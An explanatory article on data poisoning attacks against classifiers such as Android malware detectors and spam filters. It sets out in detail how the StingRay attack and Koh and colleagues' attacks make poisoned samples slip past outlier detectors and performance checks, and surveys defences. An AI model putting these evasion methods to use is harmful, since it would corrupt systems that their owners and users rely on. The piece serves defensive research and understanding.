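# Individual and Collective Inconspicuousness in Data Poisoning: How Poisoned Samples Avoid Outlier Detectors and Performance Checks

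## Poisoning attacks and the two ways they are noticed

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters samples in a machine learning model's training data. The owner unknowingly trains the model on them, and it then makes errors that suit the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers and language models. Attackers outside the laboratory have tried it too, for instance by sending millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

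The better-known way to fool a model is evasion, which changes the input rather than the model. For example, a malware author rewrites a malicious app until a malware detector lets it through. Evasion works only if the attacker controls the input. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker cannot edit that app, so they have to change the detector through the data it learns from.

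### A malware detector and its training data

A malware detector for Android apps is a classifier, a function that takes an item and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "benign" or "malicious". To build one, engineers collect a training set, a large number of apps with known labels, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that fits them.

The algorithm works on features, which are numerical attributes of the app. Drebin, one of the systems that Suciu and colleagues attacked, represents each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a given permission, calls a given system function or contains a given web address. Each of the 123,453 apps in its dataset, 5,560 of which are malware, is therefore a point in a space with 545,333 dimensions, and apps with similar features lie close together. Training divides this space into a benign and a malicious region, and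 the surface between them is the decision boundary. An attacker who wants to change the prediction on an app without modifying the app has to move the boundary past it.

According to *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually take benign apps from Google's Play Store and malicious ones from VirusTotal, an online service that runs submitted files through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. They label a file as malware if enough engines flag it. Drebin's makers used ten engines and required two detections. Researchers therefore depend on outsiders for much of their training data and on outside software for the labels. In one incident that Vassilev and colleagues list, somebody submitted similar but not identical ransomware samples through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led to misclassification of that ransomware family.

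### Kinds of poisoning

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on inputs in general. Against the malware detector, the attacker tries to cause so many false alarms or missed infections that users switch it off. Lan and colleagues tested such an attack on about 40,000 apps and found that poisoning 1% of the training set could lower detection performance by 15% at settings that keep false alarms rare.

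A targeted attack aims at one chosen input, the target instance, or at a few. In the same study, poisoning 0.015% of the training data, a handful of apps, was enough to make the malware detector flag particular benign apps while still performing well overall. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes targeted and indiscriminate attacks as two ends of a spectrum. An attack on every app from one developer would fall somewhere in the middle.

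In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For images, the trigger may be a small patch of pixels. For apps, it could be an unusual but harmless combination of features that the malware detector learns to associate with benign software. The attacker then builds this combination into new malware. A targeted attack differs in practice because it works on an input the attacker doesn't modify.

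Clean-label poisoning is defined by the attacker's capabilities, so it can serve any of these aims. The attacker does not control the labels, and each poison instance (a training sample that the attacker has planted or altered) carries the label that an honest labeller gives it. Vassilev and colleagues use the example of malware, where attackers can submit files but antivirus signatures determine their labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also sets the label. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), attackers choose the harder clean-label method because a person who checks the samples finds nothing wrong with them.

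The attack that Lan and colleagues studied does not fit neatly into either category. The attacker assigned no labels but caused antivirus engines to flag harmless apps, so an honest labeller gave those apps the wrong label.

### Where a defender can look

Before training, the owner of the malware detector can use data sanitization to remove suspicious samples. The owner gives each sample an outlier score, which measures how much it differs from the rest of the data, and removes the samples with the highest scores. Poisoned samples may stand out because an attacker who wants a large effect from few samples tends to need extreme ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, a 2026 paper on models that predict numbers, notes that such points can lie so far from the clean data that they become highly detectable.

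The owner can also measure a sample's effect on training. They train the malware detector with and without one app, and the difference in error is that app's negative impact. This can catch harmful apps that look ordinary and pass the first check, but it takes far more computation.

Finally, the owner can test the trained model on a holdout set (labelled data kept out of training). Vassilev and colleagues consider indiscriminate attacks "usually detectable" at this stage because they greatly reduce standard measures such as accuracy. They add that prevention may be preferable to detection this late, since the owner has already paid for the training and may have put the model to use.

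Defenders can also look for poisoning elsewhere. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), sorts more than 70 defences into six families. These include methods that inspect the inside of a finished model for a backdoor and methods that screen inputs once the model is in use. If someone discovers an attack after deployment, forensic techniques can trace the error back to the training samples that caused it.

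### Individually and collectively inconspicuous

Suciu and colleagues studied how serious a threat targeted poisoning is when the attacker faces realistic limits. They required an attack to use clean labels and to work on the real model after being prepared on a substitute. Their other two requirements concern stealth.

Poison instances must be individually inconspicuous, or "very similar to the existing training instances", so that none stands out when a defender examines it alone. They must also be collectively inconspicuous, leaving the model's measured overall performance almost unchanged. Suciu and colleagues express this second requirement as a bound on collateral damage, the errors that the poisoning causes on inputs other than the target. For example, an attack on a malware detector succeeds if the detector starts to pass one chosen piece of malware, but a defender may notice the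 attack if the detector also starts to pass fifty similar ones.

Suciu and colleagues' individual criterion covers two of the three places to look, a sample's appearance and its negative impact, because both checks single out one sample for removal. Only the test of the finished model bears on the collective criterion. Both criteria are in tension with the attack's goal. The poison instances must together move the decision boundary as far as the target, but each must have almost no effect alone, and the boundary must stay in place everywhere else.

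Attackers try to avoid detection because defenders discard data they find to be poisoned. A sample that a filter removes before training has no effect on the model, and if too few poison instances survive, the attack fails. A visible drop in performance comes later but can undo the whole attack, because the owner may suspect the data, clean it and retrain, or stop relying on the model. Losing the owner's trust hurts a targeted attacker too, since changing a prediction achieves little if nobody trusts the predictions. When a model is very accurate, even a small drop looks strange, so the attacker can do less damage unnoticed. Barreno and colleagues observe, from the defender's side, that users who notice a system failing may abandon it, but that the risks can be greater if they do not notice.

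### The four combinations

Some attacks meet neither criterion. Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores emails by their words, with spam messages that contained whole dictionaries. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 1% of the training emails poisoned, the strongest version of the attack cut the share of legitimate mail the filter recognised from 97% to 4.6%, which any user would notice. A check of each message's effect on accuracy also rejected every poisoned email.

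An attack can also hide its samples without hiding its damage. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to get past five kinds of outlier detector, each set to discard the most unusual 5% of the training data in each class. With 3% poison, the error of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24% despite the sanitization. The samples got past the detectors, but an owner who tested the filter on clean held-out data would see the higher error.

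An indiscriminate attack aims to lower performance, so it cannot succeed and also meet the collective criterion. Cinà and colleagues conclude that such an attack would not be feasible against customers who pay an outside firm to train a model, because the customer tests the model on delivery and would reject it. Lan and colleagues, however, write that an indiscriminate attack becomes noticeable only after deployment. The two views can both be right if they assume different test data. An owner whose only labelled apps come from the same corrupted source has no reliable data for testing the model.

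Dirty-label backdoors tend to have the opposite profile. The attacker takes samples of one class, adds the trigger and changes the label (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*). For a hate speech classifier, this puts plainly hateful sentences labeled "not hateful" into the training set, and a person who reads them will see the mistake. But the trained model can still score almost as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary text, which does not contain the trigger. Researchers who evaluate backdoors therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) recommends. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure this rate directly.

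Clean-label targeted attacks come closest to meeting both criteria. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), one attack used 60 slightly altered pictures of dogs, which still looked like dogs and were labelled as dogs, to make an image classifier misclassify a single picture of a bird. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that a model under a targeted attack keeps high accuracy on clean samples, which makes the attack hard to notice.

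### Inconspicuous to which check

Each of these attacks is inconspicuous only to certain checks, and another check may find the same poison easily. Koh and colleagues say so about their own attack. Their spam filter represents an email as a list of word counts, and a poison instance can have unremarkable counts that correspond to no grammatical sentence. Such an instance gets past the five outlier detectors, but a human reader might notice it. Similarly, an auditor who neither knows the target nor sees all the poison instances side by side is unlikely to flag the dog pictures.

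AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that some of the files submitted in the VirusTotal incident would not run, yet they still counted as members of the ransomware family. But all the submitted files had the same compile time. Investigators looked further and found that somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one original file into many variants. A single file's compile time is not suspicious, so it became evidence only when someone compared the files.

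*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned data, argues that a successful attack cannot erase all its traces. Poisoned samples must share some pattern that pushes the model in the attacker's direction, and weakening that pattern weakens the attack. This is a good reason to think there is always something to find, but a defender may still be unable to recognise it. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if many benign apps share an odd combination of permissions, the malware detector will learn it whether an attacker planted it or a popular programming kit produced it. The defender therefore has to assume something about how poison differs from ordinary data, such as that it lies far from its neighbours or creates the strongest pattern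 in the set, and an attacker who can guess the assumption can try to work around it.

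## StingRay: an attack built to meet both criteria

Suciu and colleagues designed a targeted attack, StingRay, to test whether a realistic attacker could meet all of their requirements at once. They tried it on an image classifier, the Drebin malware detector, a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities hackers will exploit, and a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach.

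StingRay uses many poisoned samples that each resemble the target a little, rather than a few close copies. A clean-label attacker can't add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label, which would be the simplest way to make the model misclassify it. Against the malware detector, the attacker could instead add a few samples that closely resemble the target but still appear benign. These would move the decision boundary a long way, but the labeller may not accept them as benign, an outlier detector may catch them, and the malware detector may start to classify other malware that resembles the target as benign.

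### The attack step by step

The attacker works with a surrogate model, an approximation of the victim's model that they train on whatever data they have. For example, if a malware author wants one particular malicious app to get past the detector, that app is the target instance and "benign" is the desired label.

1. **Choose a base instance.** The attacker goes through their training data in random order and takes the first sample that already has the desired label and lies within a set distance of the target. Here, that is a benign app with features similar to the malware's.
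2. **Copy a few features.** The attacker picks a small random selection of the target's features and gives them to the base instance, which becomes a candidate poison instance.
3. **Check its negative impact.** If this one sample does too much harm to the model's predictions, the attacker discards it.
4. **Repeat.** The attacker adds each surviving sample to the set, retrains the surrogate and looks at its prediction on the target. They stop when the set is large enough and the surrogate calls the target benign, or when the set reaches its maximum size.
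5. **Check the performance drop ratio (PDR).** If the surrogate still gets the target right, or if its overall performance has fallen too far, the attacker abandons the whole attack.

The first three steps make the poison instances individually inconspicuous, because a small change to an ordinary base instance leaves it close to where it was. In Suciu and colleagues' illustration, the target is a malicious app that can read and write the user's contacts, see the state of the Wi-Fi connection and switch Wi-Fi on. The poison instance is a benign app with two of those features, reading contacts and seeing the Wi-Fi state, neither of which would be strange in a harmless app. The attacker doesn't have to copy the most suspicious-looking features, which also helps the sample keep its benign label.

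StingRay checks the collective criterion directly only in the fifth step, when it uses the PDR to accept or reject the finished set. Until then, it doesn't measure collateral damage and relies on the small, varied changes of the second step to keep the damage low.

### The performance drop ratio

The PDR compares the poisoned model with the one the owner would have had without the attack:

PDR = performance of the poisoned model / performance of the clean model

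A value of 1 means no visible drop. Suciu and colleagues measured performance on a holdout set. They used accuracy for the images, where the classes are equally large. Accuracy would be misleading for the Drebin dataset, because less than 5% of its apps are malware and a detector that called every app benign would be more than 95% accurate. For unbalanced data like this, they used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags).

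Suciu and colleagues meant the PDR to reflect the smaller margin that an attacker has against a very accurate model, but the formula does not do this by itself. If the attacker accepts any PDR of at least 0.97, a model with 99% accuracy may fall to 96%, which quadruples its errors. A model with 60% accuracy may fall only to 58.2%, which raises its errors by less than 5%. A careful attacker would therefore have to choose a stricter threshold for more accurate models.

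### The seven constraints

Suciu and colleagues state the attack's requirements as seven constraints: success constraints, which concern the attacker's goals; defence constraints, which help the poison get past defences; and a budget constraint.

| Constraint | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate gives the target the desired label | Success | Achieves the misclassification |
| The base instance lies within a set distance of the target | Success | Keeps the necessary changes small |
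| The poison instances resemble the target to a chosen average degree | Defence | Balances the strength of each sample against its visibility |
| Each poison instance's negative impact stays below a threshold | Defence | Hides it from tests of single samples |
| The PDR stays above a threshold | Success | Hides the attack from tests of the finished model |
| The set has at least a minimum size | Defence | Leaves enough poison if a filter removes some |
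| The set has at most a maximum size | Budget | Limits cost and suspicion |

The third constraint involves a trade-off over how many features the attacker copies into each sample. Copying fewer makes outlier detectors less likely to flag the sample, but the attack then needs more samples. If the attacker copies more, each sample has a greater effect, but the labeller may give it a label the attacker doesn't want. Setting the minimum and maximum size involves a similar trade-off, because spare samples protect against filtering but cost money to plant and make up a larger share of the data.

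The paper reverses an inequality in its printed list of constraints. The list requires the PDR to be *below* its threshold, but the algorithm rejects attacks whose PDR is below it. The algorithm must be right, because a PDR of 1 means no drop, and the table above follows it. A sentence near the list makes the same mistake: "If the PDR is large, the attack might become indiscriminate". Both the constraint and this sentence would make sense if the PDR measured the size of the drop.

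The more important unresolved issue is that the main text and the appendix describe different negative impact filters. In the main text, negative impact is the difference that a sample makes to the model's loss (a measure of its error). In the appendix, the attacker discards a sample if it changes the prediction *on the target* too much. The first filter hides poison from a defender who looks for samples that harm the model in general. The second hides it from a defender who already knows which prediction went wrong and is looking for the cause, but it also makes the attacker discard the most effective samples.

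Some evidence supports each reading. In the pseudocode, the function that computes negative impact takes the training data and the new sample but not the target, which fits the general version. But the experiments use a 50% threshold, and a percentage is easier to understand as a change in the prediction on one target than as a difference in loss.

### How small changes add up

Poison samples that each barely resemble the target can together change its label. Against the malware detector, StingRay needed 77 poison instances on average, and each copied 10 of the target's features. If the target had 50 features (an invented number), the attacker would make 77 × 10 = 770 feature copies, and each feature would appear in an average of 770 / 50 ≈ 15 benign-labelled samples.

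At most a fifth of each poison instance's features are copied from the target. Any two poison instances have only about two copied features in common (10 × 10 / 50), so they need not look much like each other either. In practice, their resemblance to the target is somewhat higher than a fifth, because the attacker chose base instances that were already near it.

Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, which gives every feature a weight and flags an app if the weights of its features add up to a high enough total. Suppose the 15 extra benign examples lower the weight of each copied feature by 0.02, another invented number. The target has all 50 of those features, so its total falls by 1.0, which may be enough to get it past the detector. Another piece of malware that shares only five of them falls by 0.1 and probably stays on the malicious side. The attack can therefore move the boundary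 past one app with little collateral damage.

Real weights would move by different amounts. Fifteen more benign apps make no difference to the weight of a permission that thousands of benign apps already request, but they may matter a lot for a web address that appears in only three apps. Drebin has more than four times as many features as apps, so many of its features must be rare, and these probably account for most of the attack's effect. Not every target needs 77 samples. In a series of runs without the negative impact filter, the mean was also 77 but the median was 50, so some difficult targets raised the mean.

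### Results on four systems

Suciu and colleagues first gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim's model and data, to get an upper bound on what the attack can do. An attack succeeds when the victim's model gives the target the label the attacker wanted.

| System | Type of model | Attacks tried | Average poison instances | Success rate | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Convolutional neural network | 100 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
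| Android malware detector | Linear support vector machine | 1,717 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Exploit predictor | Linear support vector machine | 1,932 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Breach predictor | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 2,002 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The attack met the collective criterion fairly well. The malware detector had an F1 score of 94% before the attack, so a PDR of 0.99 leaves it at about 93%. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to about 76%, the largest relative drop of the four. Whether an owner would notice that depends on how closely they monitor the model. The individual criterion is harder to judge from this table, but the three defences that Suciu and colleagues tried either missed most of the attacks, damaged the model or were impractical to run, with a partial exception on the breach predictor.

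The averages for poison instances seem to cover only successful attacks. On the exploit predictor, the attacker could alter at most 20 samples, and failed attacks typically reached that limit. With a 94% failure rate, an average over all attempts would have been close to 20, so the 7 in the table describes the few easy targets. The same is true of the malware detector, where most failed attacks reached the limit of 425 samples, about 0.5% of the training set. Suciu and colleagues suspect that some malware lies too far from the decision boundary, but they could not explain what makes a target hard to attack.

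The image experiment used pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two pictures that look different to a person can still produce similar activity in a neural network's inner layers. The attacker used this to make the poison pictures produce activity close to the target's in those layers while changing at most 3.5% of each picture.

Sixteen pictures are a tiny part of the 50,000 used for training, but they gave the attacker more influence than that share suggests. Suciu and colleagues trained the network on clean data first and then updated it with batches of 32 pictures. They tried poisoning an eighth, half or all of a batch and kept the share that worked best. They also chose the easiest wrong label, the one the network already ranked second most likely. An attacker whose 16 pictures were scattered among the 50,000 from the start would probably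 do worse.

The attack also somewhat lowered the image classifier's accuracy on pictures other than the target. Suciu and colleagues found that the network had started to give test pictures resembling the target the same wrong label. They expected more specific poison to reduce these errors, though the attacker would need more of it.

### Whether the poison keeps its label

The attack depends on the labeller giving each poison instance the label the attacker wants. Suciu and colleagues tested this for the malware detector by building real apps and submitting them to VirusTotal. They planned 25,482 altered apps, each with ten added features, for 549 targets, and produced 19,632 valid files.

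VirusTotal's engines labelled 7,785 of these apps malicious, even though the Drebin dataset lists their base apps as benign. Suciu and colleagues excluded them because they thought antivirus companies had probably begun to detect the base apps themselves since Drebin's makers labelled them. Of the remaining 11,847 apps, 10,536 (89%) kept a benign label.

The exclusion is reasonable if the attacker checks that a base app still counts as benign before using it. An attacker who trusted the old labels would have got only 10,536 of 19,632 (54%) past the engines. Even if 89% got past, the engines would flag about eight of the 77 poison instances in an attack, and those eight would then train the detector to treat the copied features as signs of malware.

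The test also covers a weaker attack than the one in the table, so the good labelling result and the 50% success rate come from different versions of the attack. The altered apps in the test only had new entries in the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. The attack in the table could also copy system calls and web addresses from the app's code. When Suciu and colleagues limited the attacker to manifest features, which are about 40% of the total, the success rate fell to 32%.

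The other systems had no comparable test. The limit on changes to the pictures came from an earlier user study, in which people still labelled images correctly when up to 14% of the pixels had changed. The exploit predictor's label depends on whether an exploit for the vulnerability exists, so changing the features doesn't affect it. The breach predictor takes its labels from published breach reports, which an attacker can leave untouched by tampering only with the data about an organisation.

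### Why the two predictors were harder to attack

Although their labels were safe, the exploit and breach predictors resisted StingRay better than the other two systems because the attacker controlled only some of the features.

The exploit predictor describes each vulnerability by 72 features. Some come from Twitter, such as how often certain words appear in posts about the vulnerability. Others come from public databases, such as its severity score. The attacker can post on Twitter but cannot edit the databases or add new vulnerabilities to the training set. They can only change the Twitter discussion of existing, unexploited vulnerabilities until it resembles the discussion of the target.

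Suppose the target is a severe flaw in a popular browser. The attacker can make an obscure printer bug sound similar on Twitter, but can't change the bug's severity score or product type, so the model can still use those features to tell the two apart. The attack works only if the data contains enough unexploited vulnerabilities that already resemble the target in the features the attacker can't change, and there were usually too few.

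The breach predictor allows a cleaner comparison, because Suciu and colleagues attacked it in two scenarios. It uses 74 features of each organisation, including its size, signs of badly configured servers and how long its addresses have spent on blacklists of malicious computers. The attacker could influence only the blacklist data. In one scenario they had compromised a single blacklist, and in the other they had broken into a few organisations and could affect how these appeared on every list. The attack succeeded 5% of the time in the scenario with less control over the features and 63% of the time in the one with more. The 34% in the table is the average of these two rates.

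Limiting the attacker's control did not always weaken the attack. On the image classifier, attackers succeeded 70% of the time whether they could change a quarter of each picture or all of it, and 78% of the time when they could change three quarters. Suciu and colleagues think the restriction kept the changes smaller and more local, which made the poisoned samples less conspicuous as a set. Pixels also carry much overlapping information, so an attacker can do without some of them, whereas no number of posts can replace a severity score. This supports Suciu and colleagues' advice to build detectors on features from unrelated sources, so that an attacker who controls one source can't imitate the rest.

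### When the attacker knows less

The surrogate is another weak point. Suciu and colleagues repeated the attacks on the image classifier and the malware detector with attackers who had incomplete knowledge, this time without the negative impact filter.

Hiding features from the attacker protected the malware detector best. When the attacker knew 60% of the features, 77% of attacks made the attacker's surrogate model misclassify the target, but only 12% worked on the real detector. With 20% of the features, the figures were 79% and 3%. The surrogate's results would have given the attacker no warning of these failures. Not knowing the exact learning method hurt the attack less, leaving its success rate on the real detector at 33% to 35%.

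Against the image classifier, 71% of the attacks worked even with two thirds of each picture hidden from the attacker. Keeping features secret therefore seems useful for a detector like Drebin but nearly useless for this image classifier.

The attacker cannot measure the victim's performance, so they also have to estimate the PDR on the surrogate. Suciu and colleagues found these estimates generally accurate, but a poor surrogate can produce one that is far off. When the attacker had only 851 training apps and could modify only the manifest features, they estimated a PDR of 0.67, while the victim's actual PDR was 0.99. An attacker who followed the algorithm strictly would have called off attacks that the owner had almost no chance of noticing from the detector's performance.

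### What later defenders found

Two years later, Guo, Wang and Liu (2020) reported in *PoisHygiene* that they could detect StingRay without seeing any of the poisoned samples. They assumed a defender who receives a trained neural network and has no access to its training data. Such a defender can't look for odd samples, so meeting the individual criterion doesn't protect the attacker.

For each label, the method adjusts random noise inputs to try to make the suspect network confidently assign them that label while clean networks trained for the same task do not. This should be difficult if the suspect network is also clean, because all the networks would then assign roughly the same inputs to the label. In a poisoned network, the label also covers inputs that don't belong to it, and the search can find them. If the search succeeds for more than half of the inputs, the defender treats the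 label as poisoned.

On datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and traffic signs, at least 83% of the adjusted inputs exposed the label that StingRay had poisoned, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, only 51% did in the worst case, just above the threshold, and the false alarm rate was 10%.

Guo and colleagues repaired the networks by retraining them on some clean data and on correctly labelled inputs from a similar search. This cut StingRay's success rate from 95–98% to 0.2–7%, whereas retraining on clean data alone left it above 80%. On CIFAR-10, the repair lowered overall accuracy more than the attack did. The poisoned network's accuracy was within about a point of a clean network's, and the repair lowered it by another four points.

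These favourable results come from tests against a much heavier attack than the original. Guo and colleagues poisoned 4% to 8% of the training inputs, which is at least 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, while Suciu and colleagues used 16. Guo and colleagues also made the network misclassify pictures of a whole class, and tuned the amount of poison to reach a success rate of about 96% or more. This creates a large region of wrongly labelled inputs for the search to find. The 2018 attack targeted a single picture and would leave a much smaller region. It is doubtful that the method would find it, since the margin on CIFAR-10 was already narrow.

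In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a different attack in a similar setting, poisoning malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels. The average F1 score on clean data fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, and none of six defences brought the average attack success rate below 82%.

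## Outlier scores on input features

Data sanitization is a common defence against poisoning, and it directly tests whether poison instances are individually inconspicuous. Koh and colleagues trace the term to a 2008 paper by Cretu and colleagues, who used each sample's arrival time to help clean training data. The detectors in this section use only a sample's input features, such as an email's word counts or a photograph's pixels, and sometimes its label. Detectors that score a neural network's internal features follow much the same steps.

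The defender doesn't yet know which samples are poisoned, so they fit the detector to the whole training set. They then discard the samples with the highest outlier scores in each class, for example the top 5%, and train the model on the rest.

The percentage of samples a defender discards is a guess about how much of the data is poisoned. If the guess is too low, poison remains in the training set. Discarding 5% of a clean training set removes its most unusual samples, which the model may have few other chances to learn from. Fitting the detector to data that contains poison causes a deeper problem, because the attacker's samples help determine what it classifies as normal.

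### Five scores

Koh and colleagues tested five scores, chosen to cover a broad range of approaches. To compare them, suppose a spam filter counts only two words in each email, "meeting" and "free". The average legitimate email is at (4, 1), meaning four uses of "meeting" and one of "free", and the average spam email is at (1, 5). Two new emails are labeled "spam". Email A is long and uses both words a lot, which puts it at (5, 8). Email B is at (4, 1), the same as the average legitimate email, so its label is probably wrong.

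The simplest score is the distance from a sample to the centre (the average) of its class:

score = ‖x − c‖

Here x is the sample and c is the centre of its labelled class. Email A differs from the spam centre by (4, 3) and email B by (3, −4). Both scores are √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the detector can't distinguish a wordy spam email from a mislabelled one.

The slab score looks only at the direction that separates the two classes:

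score = |(c₁ − c₂) · (x − c)|

The spam centre c₁ minus the legitimate centre c₂ is (−3, 4). For email A the score is |(−3 × 4) + (4 × 3)| = 0, and for email B it is |(−3 × 3) + (4 × −4)| = 25. By this score, email A is completely ordinary and email B is very strange. The detector is named for the shape of the region it accepts, which lies between two parallel planes.

For the training loss score, the defender first trains a model on all the data, poison included, and then checks how badly the model fits each sample. With a linear support vector machine, the score is

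score = max(0, 1 − y(w · x))

where w holds the model's weights and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. If the weight of "meeting" is −0.5 and that of "free" is 0.4, then w · x is 0.7 for email A and −1.6 for email B. Their scores are 0.3 and 2.6. The result resembles that of the slab score, but here the training chooses the relevant direction.

The fourth score relies on the fact that features tend to occur together, so that most samples lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are features. A technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds this subspace, and the score is the distance from it:

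score = ‖x − Px‖

The score is the distance from x to Px, the closest point in the subspace, and does not depend on the label. Suppose emails typically use "click" three times for every four uses of "here". The subspace is a line in the direction (3, 4), and an email at (6, 8) lies on it and scores 0. For an email at (10, 5), the closest point on the line is (6, 8), so the difference is (4, −3) and the score is 5. Koh and colleagues kept enough directions to leave only about 5% of the data's total squared size outside the subspace.

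The last score is the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour:

score = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

With k = 5, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments, an email whose five nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 scores 3. An isolated email with neighbours at 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 scores 9.

### Clusters of poison

Koh and colleagues found that some of these detectors use scores that depend heavily on a few samples, and that an attacker can evade them by placing poisoned samples close together.

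If an attacker adds six copies of the isolated email, each copy has five neighbours at distance 0, so its nearest-neighbour score is 0 instead of 9. This is true however far the group lies from everything else.

The SVD score has a similar weakness, because the method picks the subspace that fits the data best. A single email at (10, 5) hardly affects the line through the "click" and "here" emails, but a large group there tilts the line towards itself, which lowers the scores of the whole group.

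The training loss score comes from a model trained on the same samples it scores. When poison instances form a tight group, fitting one means fitting them all, so fitting the group lowers the total training loss more than fitting one stray sample. If the poisoning works, the model fits the poison well, so the poison has a low loss. Koh and colleagues exploited this in two of their three attacks. They first chose a bad model that they wanted the defender to learn, then used only poison instances that this model would fit well.

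They conclude that anomaly detectors suit independent errors, such as noise in a natural process, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned samples. An attacker can evade a filter that deletes repeated samples by adding a little random noise, which makes the copies differ while keeping them close together. Deleting every dense group would also remove a lot of ordinary data, such as a newsletter sent to thousands of people.

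### Just inside the threshold

The class-centre and slab scores are based on averages, which a few samples can't move far, so clustering poison instances together doesn't hide them. But because the averages are stable, an attacker who knows roughly where the class centres are can predict the thresholds and keep every poison instance inside them. Koh and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the most damaging poison that passes the detector.

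Samples inside the threshold can do much harm when the data has many features. Koh and colleagues' spam data had 5,116. Suppose, unrealistically, that each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary email is then a little off-centre in every direction, and its total distance from the centre is about √5,116 ≈ 72. The threshold has to be at least that high, or the detector would discard half of the data. A poisoned sample can therefore lie 72 from the centre in a single direction and stay within the threshold.

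If the attacker adds 3% of such instances, all in the same direction, they move the average by 72 × 0.03 / 1.03 ≈ 2. This shift barely affects the class-centre detector, because 2 is small compared with 72. But ordinary emails vary by only about 1 along that direction, so the shift gives a linear model a strong new pattern to learn. The slab score only checks the direction between the class centres, so the attacker can still use thousands of others.

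A more accurate model of clean data might not help much. Koh and colleagues considered detectors built on generative models, which learn to produce realistic samples, and were sceptical. They argue that for many natural distributions, even a perfect model of the clean data would not stop an attacker from skewing the data's statistics. The example above is such a case if the features follow a normal distribution. The probability of a sample then depends only on its distance from the centre, so a poison instance at distance 72 is exactly as likely as an ordinary email at that distance, and the poison instances are improbable only as a group.

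### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that having to cluster the poison does not weaken an attack on the simplest models. Their theorem concerns a defender who discards everything outside a fixed permitted region and then trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model. If some set of poison instances inside the region leads the defender to a particular model, then a set of at most the same size, with only two distinct points, one from each class, leads to exactly the same model.

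The theorem requires the permitted region of each class to be convex, meaning that the line segment between any two permitted points stays inside the region. The class-centre, slab, loss and SVD scores all meet this requirement. The nearest-neighbour score does not, but repeated copies of a poisoned point evade it anyway.

Two further conditions hold only approximately in practice. The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, but a real attacker has to round to whole copies. It also treats the region as fixed, although the defender refits the detector when the poison changes. Koh and colleagues argue that this refitting tends to help the attacker, because clustered poison shifts the region towards itself.

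The proof uses the fact that training stops where all the pulls on the weights cancel out. Each sample pulls the weights in some direction, and a penalty on large weights pulls them back towards zero. The penalty also ensures that the pulls cancel at exactly one set of weights. The poison affects the result only through its total pull, so any other poison with the same total pull at those weights produces the same model.

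In a support vector machine, a sample has no pull on the model if the model classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin. Any other sample pulls in proportion to its features. Two poisoned emails at (4, 2) and (6, 4), both labeled "spam", have a total pull of (10, 6), the same as two copies of an email at (5, 3). The detector also accepts this email, because it lies halfway between the other two and the detector's accepted region is convex. The attacker can merge all the poisoned spam in this way, and then all the poisoned legitimate mail. The two classes have to be merged separately because the label reverses the direction of a sample's pull.

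The proof is harder for logistic regression because samples influence the model to different degrees, so the merged point has to be a weighted average. Most of that part of the proof shows that the merged set never needs more copies than the original. The result extends to other loss functions of a similar shape. For a support vector machine with k classes, the number of distinct points that suffice rises to k(k − 1), or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

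The theorem shows that any damage possible with scattered poison is also possible with clustered poison, which is harder for several of the detectors to catch. It doesn't establish how much damage an attacker can do.

### Results on spam and film reviews

Koh and colleagues measured the damage by training linear support vector machines on several datasets, including Enron, a collection of legitimate and spam emails, and IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews. The attacker could add 3% poisoned data, which is about 124 emails for Enron, and each detector discarded 5% of each class. The team ran every attack against each of the five detectors separately and counted only the lowest error each attack caused, because an attacker may not know which detector the defender uses.

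| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

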